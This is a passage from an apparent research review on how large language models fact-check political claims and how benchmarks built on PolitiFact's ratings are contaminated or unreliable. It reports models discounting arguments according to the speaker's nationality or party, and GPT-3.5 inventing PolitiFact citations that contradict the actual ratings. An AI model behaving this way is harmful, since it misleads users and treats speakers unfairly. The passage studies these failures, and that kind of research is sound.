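A cue can have a much larger effect when it conflicts with the content of the statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short opinion pieces on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner from China and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every piece under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The piece either had no stated author or was attributed to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models.

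With no author given, average agreement was usually above 90 percent. Attributing the pieces to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, with the largest drop, 6.2 points, in DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Grok 2, but only 2.6 for o3-mini. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with pieces attributed to Chinese authors.

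One piece argued for recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek rated its agreement with the piece at 85 percent when the author was described as "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China", explaining that someone from China would be expected to accept the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a case for universal public health care fell from 95 percent to 0 when the author was described as "a person from the USA". In both cases, the models seem to have assumed that people share their government's views, and gave low ratings to pieces that contradicted those views. These ratings measure agreement with opinions, so the numbers do not carry over to fact-checking. But a model that used the same shortcut on a factual claim would be judging whether the speaker was likely to say it instead of whether it was true.

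Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, found a similar effect with political parties. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked four models (two from OpenAI and two from Meta) whether each was positive, neutral or negative about immigration. Each statement appeared either with no party or with one of four party names. Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" answer by 13.9 points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a "negative" one by 17.2 points. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, these two party names also swayed human readers, but the names of the two centrist parties affected only the models.

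The researchers ran each prompt ten times and got fairly consistent answers, so chance cannot explain shifts of this size. On 200 statements about less divisive subjects, the party names made no systematic difference. Using the party name can be legitimate in this task, because it can help establish what a statement means. For example, "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be welcoming or hostile, and the speaker's party is a reasonable clue to which. A flip rate alone cannot show whether the party name clarified the meaning or distorted the judgment.

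A researcher can vary both the source and the content of an argument to separate a general dislike of the source from a reaction to the match between source and content. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered experiment of this kind. Models rated the strength of identically worded policy arguments, attributed to different sources, from 0 to 1. The table gives the average ratings by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for two arguments about American AI policy, attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and to the College Republicans.

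| | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 in favour of the Republicans |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 in favour of CODEPINK |

CODEPINK lost a great deal on the argument it would be unlikely to make and nothing on the other. If the model simply favoured one group, the difference would be about the same for both arguments. Two Claude models showed similar effects, while GPT-4o's were small for every pair of sources. Loi warns that his experiment did not vary familiarity or expertise separately from expected position, so the mismatch is a likely but unproven explanation.

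In an earlier exploratory study, Loi attributed arguments to named German politicians. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping the country's limit on public debt 0.65 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit. The same argument received 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another conversation, an argument for *reforming* the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to Lindner, because his apparent change of mind made it more credible. A mismatch between speaker and position thus lowered one rating and raised the other. Each conversation presented several sources in turn, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

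The results of swapping named politicians on LIAR statements would be harder to interpret, because a name implies a state, a party, a voting record and known opinions. Changing the name also changes the meaning of any statement about "I" or "my plan", and a model that remembers the original quotation might respond to the false attribution. A fair test would need claims about the outside world that either politician could plausibly have made.

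### Is it an injustice to the speaker?

These experiments try to detect what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*, which occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to believe the speaker less than the evidence warrants. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes her description of it as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". The injustice lies in doubting a claim because of the speaker's group rather than because the claim contradicts the evidence. AlDahoul and Zaki apply the idea to fact-checking, since a system that rates some speakers as less credible than others determines whose claims get scrutiny.

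The charge fits some of these results better than others. Random flips are unfair to the person who gets the wrong verdict, but they are not prejudice, because the same speaker could as easily have benefited. A directional effect comes closer to prejudice. Given the same 1,000 statements, Gemma-3 12B would call about 23 more false under men's titles than under women's. This is a small disadvantage based on group membership, but it affects men, and Fricker's work is mainly about groups that already have less social power. Raising a statement's falsity rating when its speaker has two earlier false posts is different, because the doubt rests on what that person did. It can still be excessive if fact-checkers have scrutinized that person more than others.

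The Taiwan example is the clearest case. A Chinese citizen who supports Taiwanese independence holds a view that their government rejects, and DeepSeek rated the argument lower for that reason. A system that worked this way would be most dismissive of people who disagree with the majority of their own group, and those people often have the most to lose by speaking.

A speaker can lose credibility even if a program has no prejudice of its own, only patterns learned from text, though that distinction matters for deciding whom to blame. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) argues that models can absorb prejudices from their training text and amplify them, which further disadvantages marginalised groups. Its main example is a test in which GPT-3.5 produced false stories on request. This shows that a model will repeat a prejudiced claim, but not that it rates particular speakers as less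 credible. Counterfactual tests are better evidence of that, and so far they have found almost no effect from a speaker's job in the commercial models.

### Hiding the speaker

The obvious remedy is to remove the speaker from the prompt so that a job title cannot affect the verdict. Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the statements. Other researchers include the speaker on purpose. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, each claim came with a field that named its originator.

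Telling a model to ignore the speaker is less reliable than deleting the speaker's name. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added an instruction not to take the party into account, the party names had about as much influence as before. Deleting the name still leaves clues to the speaker's identity in the wording, such as "my husband" or "my years as governor", which is why Chalehchaleh and colleagues had to search the statements for signs of gender.

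The main drawback of hiding the speaker is that some statements, such as "I said no to these big bank bailouts", cannot be judged without knowing who said them. Removing the speaker should do no harm for the statements in LIAR-New that are clear on their own, but these are fewer than half. For many of the others, it would replace a possible bias with a guess about who is speaking.

Hiding names can also have less predictable effects. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well three models reported the positions of German and Dutch parties from supplied passages. In one comparison they replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A". GPT-5.4 tended to tone down the parties' language, but did so less when the German names were hidden. When the passages were vague, the labels slightly improved the answers for most parties but clearly worsened them for BSW,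 a new German party, in two of the three models. The evidence on BSW is thin, since only 17 of the 38 questions covered it.

Loi makes the more basic objection that ignoring the source is a policy that needs defending like any other, because the source is sometimes evidence. When a conservative think tank argues for a carbon tax, it goes against what its supporters expect, and that may be a reason to take the argument more seriously. He complains that current models mix up the separate questions of whether the source would really say this, whether the source is reliable, and whether the argument is good. The case for using the source is strongest when nobody can check the claim, and Loi accepts that ignoring the source is appropriate where people can inspect the claim directly, as they usually can in fact-checking. For example, people can check the state's accounts to see whether Connecticut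 takes 25 cents on the dollar from slot machines.

A fact-checking program could get most of the benefit of both approaches by using one step to rewrite the statement so that it stands alone, and a separate step to judge the result without information about the speaker. "Four out of 10 homicides are committed by gun in this city" would become a claim about a named city in a named year. This wouldn't prevent bias when the claim is about the speaker. "Lloyd Doggett voted against the bank bailout" has to keep the name, so a model that treats Democrats and Republicans differently could still do so. The rewriting step could also introduce bias, for example by choosing a harsher reading of an ambiguous statement when it comes from one party. Researchers could check for this by changing the speaker's party and counting how often the rewritten claim changes in meaning, then changing the speaker's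 star sign instead as a control.

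## Checking a claim versus finding its published rating

A model can judge a claim by weighing evidence, recalling a rating that appeared in its training data, or looking the rating up while answering. For the claim that Bernie Sanders voted against the Brady Bill, it could examine the votes in Congress, where Sanders voted no five times. It could also recall that PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True, or search the web and open PolitiFact's article. The answer would count as correct on LIAR in all three cases, but only weighing evidence works for a claim that nobody has checked yet.

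### Ratings in the training data

*Contamination* means that the test statements or their ratings are in a model's training data. LIAR is very exposed to it because Wang released the dataset in 2017 with each statement on the same line as its label, and PolitiFact's articles have been online even longer. In *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) point out that OpenAI's GPT models learned partly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages collected since 2008. OpenAI keeps the full training data private, so outsiders cannot check which fact-checks it includes.

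A researcher can delete LIAR's credit history columns, which also give away labels, but cannot delete what a model has already learned.

Exposure does not guarantee recall, however. GPT-4 matched 28.1 percent of LIAR's six-way labels from the statements alone, against a majority baseline of 20.9 percent. Suppose that it remembered the exact label for a share *m* of the statements and did no better than the baseline on the rest. Then

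*m* + 0.209(1 − *m*) = 0.281, which gives *m* ≈ 0.09

On these assumptions, GPT-4 had memorized about one label in eleven, or fewer if it judged some of the other statements on their merits. It could still have memorized that fact-checkers disputed a claim without memorizing the exact label, which would help more on the two-way task.

The Brady Bill claim shows how a model can miss a rating that was easy to find. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True in July 2015 (Qiu 2015, *Did Bernie Sanders vote against background checks and waiting periods*) and repeated the rating in a later article about Hillary Clinton's version of the claim. Joe Biden said nearly the same thing in March 2020, and PolitiFact again rated it Mostly True (Jacobson 2020, *Did Bernie Sanders vote against the Brady Bill five times?*). All three articles appeared before GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, but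 GPT-3.5 told Buchholz that the claim was false.

Quelle and Bovet argue that memorizing old fact-checks can be an advantage because false claims recur. A model that had memorized the 2015 rating would have correctly rated Biden's statement in 2020. But a high score from memorization is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a new claim. Memorized ratings can also go out of date, especially for statements about jobs or prices "today".

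### Statements newer than the training data

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing a model on statements that PolitiFact checked after the model's *training cut-off*, the date when its training data ends. Pelrine and colleagues built LIAR-New for this purpose. GPT-4 did better on it than the fine-tuned models, which suggests it could judge many statements without having seen their ratings.

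Such a test is imperfect because a model's training cut-off is rarely a sharp date. OpenAI said only that the "vast majority" of GPT-4's training data cut off in September 2021, so Pelrine and colleagues dropped 27 statements from that month. A new statement can also repeat an old one, as Biden's did, and the model may then reproduce the earlier rating from its training data.

These tests also become outdated as newer models are trained. The claims in LIAR-New were made after the training cut-off of the GPT-4 of 2023, but before that of a model trained in 2026. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, used older datasets because even the recent ones came out before their models' training cut-offs.

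Comparing a model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cut-off might indicate how much it relies on memory. Quelle and Bovet did this with 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022, 500 for each rating, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the statement, the speaker and the date. If the models had relied heavily on remembered ratings, their accuracy should have fallen after September 2021, but it rose over the years and showed no sudden drop.

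This result is hard to interpret. OpenAI kept adjusting its models using human feedback, which may have added newer knowledge. Quelle and Bovet also balanced the ratings across the whole sample but not within each year, so the share of false claims may have grown over time. In LIAR-New, whose statements date from 2021 and 2022, 85 percent are on the "false" side. Both models were better at recognising false claims than true ones, so a growing share of false claims could have hidden a drop in accuracy.

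A drop in performance after the training cut-off would also have been ambiguous. The training data would lack news of the events as well as the ratings, and the missing news alone might explain the drop.

### DeVerna and colleagues' test of 15 models

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and colleagues tested how much looking up information helps models check claims. They collected PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024, removed 298 Flip-O-Meter items, a type LIAR had kept, and compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 of the remaining claims.

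DeVerna and colleagues gave each model the claim and the name of whoever made it, but not the date. The model could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not enough information", and some models could also search the web. The researchers then repeated the test with summaries of PolitiFact articles added to the prompt. Supplying documents with the claim is called *retrieval*. The table gives macro F1 for nine of the models, and the middle column gives scores with web search for models that had a version tested with it.

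| Model | Claim and speaker only | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
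| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | | 0.91 |

Without search or summaries, the standard models had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3. Always answering False would give a macro F1 of only 0.08, but it would match 31.5 percent of the labels, more than the 27 percent that GPT-4o matched. The missing dates probably hurt the models' performance on claims about "today".

*Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, did only slightly better. Compared with similar standard models, o1 gained 0.12, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.06 and o3-mini gained 0.01, an average of about 0.06. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 0.03. The small gains are unsurprising, because reasoning longer about a 2011 state budget does not help a model that never learned the figures. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have memorized more of the facts.

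Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. The two Gemini models did slightly worse with search. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its answers and Flash Thinking in none, so both models probably made little use of the search results.

The GPT models often found PolitiFact's verdict. GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim in 46 percent of its answers, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44 percent. When the prompt included the PolitiFact summaries, GPT-4o's share rose to 59 percent. Without the summaries, about seven in ten of the answers with any links included a link to that article. A model may read a page without linking to it, so the share of answers that drew on the article could be higher.

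*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines the same problem in other benchmarks, where models with search access find the answers online. In one medical benchmark, a search could turn up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The paper recommends blocking access to such pages, keeping test sets private, and publishing each model's searches and the pages it visited so that others can check for copied answers. The problem is much worse for PolitiFact claims, because PolitiFact publishes its rating of every claim.

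### What the score of 0.90 means

The best results came from a database that DeVerna and colleagues built. GPT-3.5 summarised each PolitiFact article in a paragraph, and the researchers added PolitiFact's verdict at the end. The database had 24,451 entries, including one for every claim in the test. For each claim, a program found the entries closest in meaning to the speaker's name and the statement, and put the top three, six or nine into the prompt.

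The right article was among the top three results for 96 percent of claims and the top six for 98 percent, so almost every prompt contained the rating that the model was supposed to predict. A program with no knowledge of politics could have scored well by copying the rating from the top result. The score of 0.90 mainly measures whether the system found the right article and the model repeated its verdict.

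The models did not always copy the published rating correctly. With six summaries, GPT-4o matched 86 percent of the labels, so for at least 12 percent of the claims it gave a different answer even though the right rating was in its prompt. Some of these errors probably came from confusing False with Pants on Fire. When the version of GPT-4o with web search also received six summaries, it correctly labelled 93 to 98 percent of the claims in each of the other five categories, but only 64 percent of the Pants on Fire claims, many of which it labelled False. The database search was also less successful for Pants on Fire claims, so some prompts may have lacked the right entry.

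DeVerna and colleagues concluded that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, and that they reason well enough once they have it. Their test cannot establish that the models reason well enough, because the information included the answer. The small Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 with the same summaries, which suggests that even using a supplied answer takes some ability.

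The test shows that a model can connect a claim to an existing fact-check, which is useful because people repeat false claims for years after fact-checkers have debunked them. But the task was easier than checking claims in practice. Every claim was in the database, and the program searched with PolitiFact's own wording, whereas a person who heard the claim would probably paraphrase it. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, for which no entry would exist.

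### Taking the verdict out of the article

In a similar test in 2023, Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full PolitiFact article for each statement in LIAR-New, then repeated the test with the verdict removed. A program removed the verdict by finding the last sentence containing "true", "false" or "pants" and deleting that sentence and everything after it.

| What GPT-4 received | Version | Macro F1, two-way |
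|---|---|---|
| Statement only, scored from 0 to 100 | March 2023 | 60.5 |
| Statement and article without the verdict | March 2023 | 78.7 |
| Statement and article without the verdict | June 2023 | 90.6 |
| Statement and article without the verdict | August 2023 | 90.7 |
| Statement and full article | August 2023 | 98.6 |

When the article included the verdict, GPT-4 was almost always right. Removing the verdict lowered its score by only 7.9 points, so it could usually work out the rating from the rest of the article. This is better evidence that a model can reason from good information than the 0.90 result is. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because Pelrine and colleagues used two labels and DeVerna and colleagues used six.

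Even without the verdict, the article is much more helpful than raw evidence. A reporter has already found the right documents, interviewed experts, left out what did not matter and arranged the rest to support a conclusion. The program also deleted only the end of the article, so the remaining text could still describe a claim as misleading. As with LIAR-PLUS, a high score shows that a model can follow a fact-checker's argument, but not that it could have done the research.

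The scores also depended on the version of GPT-4. The March version did much better than the June version when it had to answer 0 or 1 immediately, but was 11.9 points worse at using the article.

### Searching without the fact-checkers

A harder and more realistic test lets a model search the web but hides the fact-checkers' articles. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues tested Llama models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims. They left out social-media posts, which were mostly false, and merged Pants on Fire into False, leaving five labels. For each claim, a program took the top ten web results, excluding well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". The models also received each claim's speaker and context.

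Quelle and Bovet let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write their own Google searches, up to three per claim, and removed all PolitiFact pages from the results. The table shows their accuracy averaged over the six ratings.

| Model | Task and measure | No search | Search without fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | five labels, macro F1 | 0.314 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | two labels, macro F1 | 0.722 | 0.747 |
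| GPT-3.5 | two-way accuracy | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | two-way accuracy | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | six-way accuracy | 24.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4 | six-way accuracy | 36.7% | 34.4% |

Most of the gains were small, and GPT-4 matched the exact rating slightly less often when it could search. On the two-way task, search made GPT-4 more likely to call claims true. Its accuracy rose by about 10 points on claims with the three "true" ratings and fell by about 4 points on the others. On Mostly False claims, accuracy fell from 68.7 to 55.8 percent. One possible reason is that search results often support the accurate part of a misleading claim but omit the context the speaker left out.

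In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o gained 0.50 from web search that could find PolitiFact's articles. Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.037 from web search without access to those articles. The missing fact-checks probably explain much of the gap, but they may not explain all of it because the models, search tools and labels also differed.

Results from the filtered searches may understate what a model could do. Sahitaj and colleagues used the claim itself as the search query and gave the models only short snippets, whereas a good researcher would try several queries and read the documents. Quelle and Bovet tried adding text from the full pages, but the models could not handle that much text, and selecting the most relevant passages gave no improvement over Google's previews. PolitiFact's reporters also look at other fact-checkers' work, so a model without access to it has less information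 than they do.

Some failures came from evidence that the search missed. One model, checking a claim about whether a beer brand was American, found pages describing the company as American and called the claim false. The claim was true because foreign investors had bought the company. In another case, the model found reports of an American payment to Iran but could not establish whether it was a ransom. It answered Half True, while PolitiFact had rated the claim Mostly False. Better searching would probably have corrected the beer verdict, but the Iran verdict depended more on how to describe a payment whose purpose was disputed.

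Filtered search results can also contain the answer. Sahitaj and colleagues show the results for a claim in a *New York Times* editorial that a map circulated by Sarah Palin's political action committee had incited a shooting. According to one result, the newspaper later issued a correction. The correction is legitimate evidence, and the model correctly answered False. But it came after the claim, and a search years later can make a claim easier to judge than it was at the time.

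Searches can help more on other datasets. *ClaimCheck* (2025) tests a system built around the small model Qwen3-4B on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. Qwen3-4B was right 52.0 percent of the time without evidence, and the system reached 76.4 percent with live web searches. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 53.2 percent without evidence. How much of the system's gain came from judging evidence depends on how often the searches turned up a published fact-check.

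### Where the evidence sits in the prompt

A model may misjudge a claim even when its prompt contains the right evidence, if other text surrounds that evidence. Bernardelle and colleagues tested this by asking five open models whether evidence supported or refuted claims from three datasets. The evidence came from Wikipedia and similar sources. They placed it at 11 different points in prompts of roughly 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and filled the remaining space with irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas.

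Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end of the prompt, and tended to fall as prompts got longer. On the FEVEROUS dataset, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 62 percent of the time with no evidence and 82 percent with the evidence alone. When the evidence was in the middle of a 16,000-token prompt, its accuracy fell to 52 percent, worse than with no evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was much steadier and on average did better with evidence than without it, wherever the evidence was.

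These results may explain why full web pages did not help Quelle and Bovet's models. They matter less for DeVerna and colleagues' database, which supplied short summaries, and scores barely changed whether it supplied three, six or nine. A system that searches the web should probably select a few relevant passages and put them first or last.

Bernardelle and colleagues also tested the models from memory, without evidence. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate change, the models scored between 72 and 83 percent. The recall figures imply that about 72 percent of those claims had the same label, so the weakest model did no better than always choosing that label would.

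### A cited source is not a check

A verdict that comes with a source looks more trustworthy than one without. Buchholz asked GPT-3.5 to give the name, date and author of its evidence, or to state that it had none. The model could not search the web, so it produced its citations, like its verdicts, by predicting likely text.

For the Brady Bill claim, GPT-3.5 cited a PolitiFact article dated February 18, 2016, with a title saying that Sanders had voted *for* the bill. A reader who saw only the verdict and the citation would think PolitiFact had rejected the claim, when it had rated it Mostly True. Some of Buchholz's other examples have similar problems.

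| Claim | PolitiFact's rating | GPT-3.5's verdict | Evidence that GPT-3.5 gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia was depriving 25,000 veterans of health coverage by rejecting a Medicaid expansion | True | False | A supposed PolitiFact quotation saying there was no evidence for the claim |
| Under Rosemary Lehmberg, a Texas district attorney's office convened the grand jury that indicted Rick Perry | True | False | A supposed PolitiFact article saying that the office had convened a grand jury to investigate Perry |
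| Unemployment was 4.4 percent for college graduates and over 10 percent for people without a college education | True | Mostly True | Figures for August 2021, years after the claim |
| Chinese prostitution money was allegedly behind groups funding a congressman's Republican majority | Pants on Fire | Pants on Fire | None |

GPT-3.5 rated the Lehmberg claim false, but the evidence supports it. For the unemployment claim, it used figures from the wrong year because it lacked the statement's date. Its last verdict was correct, but it reported having no evidence. It may have memorized the rating or guessed from how outlandish the claim sounds.

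These few selected examples don't show how often GPT-3.5 invented evidence, but they do show that it can give a correct verdict without support or a wrong one with a convincing citation. To check a verdict, a reader has to find the source, confirm that it contains what the model reported, and decide whether it supports the verdict. Models that search the web make this easier because they can link to real pages, but a link to PolitiFact shows only that the model found the page. The Lehmberg example shows why the reader still has to decide whether the source supports the verdict.

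### The political leaning of cited sources

When a model searches, the sources it chooses can affect its verdicts and how people see them. DeVerna and colleagues found that the two GPT search models cited PolitiFact most often. FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and government websites were also among the top ten sources.

The researchers scored each site for reliability and political leaning. The reliability scores, from 0 to 100, come from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. The leaning scores come from a dataset based on who shared links to each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, and range from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). PolitiFact scores 100 for reliability and −0.3 for leaning.

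Nearly 99 percent of the cited sources counted as generally credible, according to Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. But the sources leaned left overall. The pattern remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact and when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with ratings that combine several other lists.

DeVerna and colleagues offer two explanations for the lean. The models or their search tools may favour left-leaning sites, or the sites with the most reliable information on these claims may have more Democratic readers. In the second case, a search tool that selected sources only for reliability would still produce a left-leaning list. Researchers could test this by comparing the pages each model cited with all the reliable pages available on the same claim. If left-leaning pages made up a larger share of the model's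 citations than of that pool, the model or its search tool would be adding a bias.

The leaning score also describes a site's audience rather than its content. A government unemployment table contains the same figures whether Democrats or Republicans share it more often. A left-leaning list of sources therefore does not prove that the verdicts were unfair to Republicans. To test that, researchers would have to compare the models' errors on Republicans' and Democrats' statements to see whether they tended to make one party look less truthful than PolitiFact's ratings did.

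## Whether PolitiFact ratings can serve as the correct answers

Comparing a model's verdicts with PolitiFact's ratings reveals the model's mistakes only if the ratings are right. The ratings are *reliable* if another careful checker, working separately, would give each statement the same rating, and *valid* if they match how true each statement is. Reliable ratings can still be invalid, because two checkers can make the same mistake. But unreliable ratings cannot all be valid, because when two checkers rate a statement differently, at least one of them is wrong.

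### What a kappa of 0.82 tells us

Two checkers who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Wang reported for LIAR, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two checkers, A and B, judge two sets of 100 statements as true or false. The first set has equal numbers of true and false statements, while most statements in the second are false.

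| | Even mixture | Mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Both say true | 45 | 5 |
| Both say false | 40 | 80 |
| Only A says true | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says true | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the even mixture, A calls 55 statements true and B calls 50 true. If they guessed at those rates, both would say "true" for 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5 percent of statements and both would say "false" for 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5 percent, so they would agree on 50 percent by chance. The same calculation gives 78 percent for the second set, where nearly every statement is false. The checkers disagree about 15 statements in each set, so their agreement exceeds chance by much less in the second.

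Wang reports a kappa of 0.82 for agreement between PolitiFact's rulings and people who read 200 of its reports, but he doesn't give the underlying counts. If the readers used all six labels about equally often, chance agreement would be about 17 percent, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed with roughly 85 percent of the rulings. They would then have disagreed with about 30 of the 200, even though they had the reporter's whole argument.

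The check also left out most of the steps on which fact-checkers can disagree. A fact-checker has to find evidence, decide what the words mean, and decide how serious any fault is. Wang's readers started from a report that already contained the evidence and an interpretation of the words. For example, Nancy Pelosi claimed that the health care law would give "everybody" lower rates, better care and easier access to it. PolitiFact rated this False, reasoning that some people would pay more and that "everybody" means every person. A reader who accepts both points will agree with the rating. A fact-checker who had seen only the television interview might have taken "everybody" as ordinary exaggeration, which PolitiFact's principles allow for, and rated the claim Half True.

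Measuring reliability would require a second team of journalists to rate the 200 statements without seeing the reports. Studies that compare fact-checking organisations come closest to this.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives misleading claims one to four "Pinocchios". In a first version of the study, reported by Poynter (2017), Lim found 71 pairs of fact-checks about the same or a comparable claim by a 2016 presidential candidate. For the article published in 2018, Lim drew on 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the *Post* and found 77 pairs, according to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023).

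Lim converted both scales to five steps. None of the 71 pairs combined one organisation's best rating with either of the other's two worst. But Lim also divided each scale in two, with True, Mostly True and Half True on one side and PolitiFact's lower ratings on the other, and 15 pairs, or 21 percent, fell on opposite sides. In at least seven of these, the two ratings were close, such as Mostly False from PolitiFact and Two Pinocchios from the *Post*.

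Poynter called the result misleading for that reason, and Glenn Kessler, who wrote the *Post*'s fact-checks, said there was a "fuzzy line" between Two and Three Pinocchios. Poynter was not neutral, since it owned the newspaper that ran PolitiFact, but the objection is a fair defence of the fact-checkers. It is also a serious problem for LIAR, because the two-way task divides PolitiFact's scale in the same place and gives no credit to a model that falls on the wrong side of the line.

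*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), a much larger comparison, gave a more favourable result. Lee and colleagues collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all from January 2016 to August 2022. A program matched claims with similar wording and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. After the researchers merged Pants on Fire with False, 521 of these, or 69.6 percent, had the same rating on both sites. They then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

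| Reason for the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes has extra ratings, such as Satire and Miscaptioned |
| Different focus | 59 | Members of Congress gave themselves a 21 percent raise: False on Snopes, Mostly False on PolitiFact because their office budgets had risen |
| Claims not quite the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot (True), only one person died that day (False) |
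| Snopes could not yet decide | 13 | The rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack: Unproven, then False on PolitiFact three days later |
| Contradictory ratings | 1 | What Ben Carson meant by "anyone" in a column about voter fraud |

Lee and colleagues treat all but the last row as minor and conclude that the sites almost never conflict. That is reasonable for a reader deciding whether to trust fact-checkers, but too generous for scoring a model, because minor differences count as errors on a benchmark. For example, Snopes's answer on the congressional raise would be marked wrong on LIAR's six-way task.

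If we leave out the 57 mismatched claims and the 98 differences of scale, PolitiFact and Snopes gave the same rating to 521 of 594 claims, or 88 percent. Even this figure probably overstates their reliability. Most claims that fact-checkers choose are false, which makes agreement by chance more likely, and the sites don't work in isolation. PolitiFact's article about DMX, for example, cited Snopes's article.

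Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, examined where PolitiFact and the *Post* disagreed about Donald Trump's statements. The *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims contained 77.4 percent of 513 statements that he made as president and that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. It contained only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True.

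The researchers could compare the severity of the two ratings for 109 statements, and the correlation was 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The two organisations agreed almost perfectly on Pants on Fire statements, while the number of Pinocchios for Half True statements looked random. The *Post*'s data included only ratings from Two to Four Pinocchios, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Only six statements had ratings two categories apart. One was Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it Four Pinocchios, and PolitiFact rated it Half True because Trump had once received an award for donating land.

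Half True matters most for LIAR because the two-way task counts it as "true". Of the 68 Trump statements that PolitiFact rated Half True, 44 were in the *Post*'s list of false or misleading claims. If a model answered "false" to those 44, its answers would match the *Post*'s list, but the two-way task would mark them all wrong.

Markowitz and colleagues also ran a small version of the test that Wang's check left out. All four researchers separately checked ten statements without consulting any published fact-check. They agreed on eight, and on each of the other two, one researcher was uncertain and the others said false. This suggests that people can reproduce a verdict of "false" from scratch. But both organisations had already found fault with all ten statements, so none was clearly true, and the researchers did not rate degrees of falsehood.

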